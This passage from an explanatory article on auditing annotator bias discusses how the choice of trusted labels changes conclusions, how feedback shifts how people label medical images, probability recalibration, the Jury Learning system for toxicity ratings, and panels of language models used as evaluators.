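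Conclusions about individual differences also changed. More extraverted students were less accurate when judged against the repository's labels (odds ratio 0.89) but slightly more accurate when judged against the panel's (1.13), though the latter result was not significant. The estimated effect of neuroticism reversed the other way, from higher accuracy to lower. Baltay and colleagues do not treat any of this as a finding about personality, because 51 students are too few to test six traits reliably. But an auditor looking for the kind of person who makes biased judgments could easily mistake such results for one.

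The new panel was not necessarily more accurate than the repository. Its members agreed only slightly when grading independently (kappa 0.18), and they gave higher grades on average than the repository did, so they may simply have been stricter. An auditor with two credible sets of trusted answers should report each annotator's bias relative to each set.

Trusted answers can also go out of date. *The Consensus Trap* cites evidence that people tagged race and weight in images more often during periods of social unrest, while the datasets kept those labels indefinitely.

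### Feedback that changes how people label

Trusted answers used to measure annotators can also influence them. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a website where users label medical images in contests for prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition, but their share of the images on which users received feedback was set to either 20% or 50%. Some users answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

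When blasts made up 50% of the feedback, users missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms. A model fitted to someone's labels would therefore make them look more or less cautious depending on the feedback the website showed. An auditor who compares annotators should check that they received the same proportion of blasts in their feedback.

The researchers then tried to correct the stated probabilities with the formula

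new log-odds = α × (old log-odds) + β

α and β were estimated from the images with known answers. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, a probability of 0.35 becomes 0.62, which turns a "no" into a "yes".

When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, correcting each user separately raised the share of blasts missed from roughly 35–40% to about 60%. False alarms fell from 10–15% to about 3%.

This is likely because a person who can't distinguish the cells well should rarely be more than 50% sure that a cell is a blast when only 20% of cells are blasts. Such a person can state accurate probabilities and still miss most of the blasts. An auditor who wants accurate probabilities would call this person unbiased, but one who wants equal error rates for blasts and harmless cells would not.

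Averaging nine of these cautious probabilities gives another cautious probability, even though nine people who lean the same way are stronger evidence than one. Epping and colleagues therefore applied the formula again to the averages. The group then missed about 9% of blasts, and its false alarm rate stayed at about 3%. Majority votes from users who answered yes or no missed 28%. The second correction improved the group's labels, but it doesn't show which users were biased.

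### Choosing whose judgment counts

When people reasonably disagree, someone has to decide whose view prevails. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that makes this choice explicit. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The 17,280 raters averaged about 31 ratings each.

The system works in four steps:

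1. A neural network learns to predict each rater's score from the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographic groups.
2. The user describes a jury, for example twelve seats with six for women and six for men.
3. The system draws 100 juries at random from raters who fit the description, predicts every juror's score for a new comment and averages the scores within each jury.
4. The median of those averages is the verdict.

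The jury model's predictions were off by an average of 0.61 points per rater, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier and 0.81 for a version whose only information about the raters was their groups. The ordinary classifier was also much less accurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12 points, than for Asian raters, with 0.83. The jury model's errors for the same two groups were 0.65 and 0.62.

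The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose a score above 1 counts as toxic, and a comment gets 0.8 from members of one group and 1.5 from members of another. A jury with nine members of the first group and three of the second gives it 0.98. Replacing one juror from the first group with one from the second raises the score to 1.03, which changes the verdict to toxic.

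When 16 online moderators designed juries, they gave non-White raters 2.9 times their share in the original data. About 14% of the verdicts differed from those of the ordinary classifier, mostly on comments that divided the raters more than usual. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the moderators' choices, because the two systems also made their predictions in different ways. A fairer test would compare the moderators' juries with juries drawn at random from all the raters.

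An auditor could use a jury's verdict as the standard for bias in place of a simple majority. This would make the choice of standard visible, but the auditor would still have to defend it. Someone could still choose prejudiced jurors or leave out the people most affected. Gordon and colleagues suggest that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that others can object. They also warn that a platform might use the jury to avoid responsibility for its decisions.

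The verdicts also depend on the models of the jurors. Taking the median limits the damage from bad predictions about a few jurors, but not from errors that affect most of them. Lowmanstone and colleagues later found that such models are least accurate for people who often disagree with others. This is a particular concern because a user may add a seat precisely to include a dissenting view.

Later work has done more to improve the predictions than to improve how jurors are chosen. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a network with specialised parts that use raters' demographics. The network matched or outperformed jury learning on every dataset and trained about twice as fast. But the reported accuracy scores compare average ratings for each text, so they don't show that the network predicts individual raters better.

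*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses "jury" to mean a panel of language models that evaluate text. For each case, the system picks the models it predicts will be most reliable. This jury does not represent different people's views, and its designers need a standard before they can say which models are reliable. On a task of checking whether sources supported generated answers, the jury became less reliable as the answers grew longer and more complex. When even the best-ranked models struggled, combining them did not make the result reliable.
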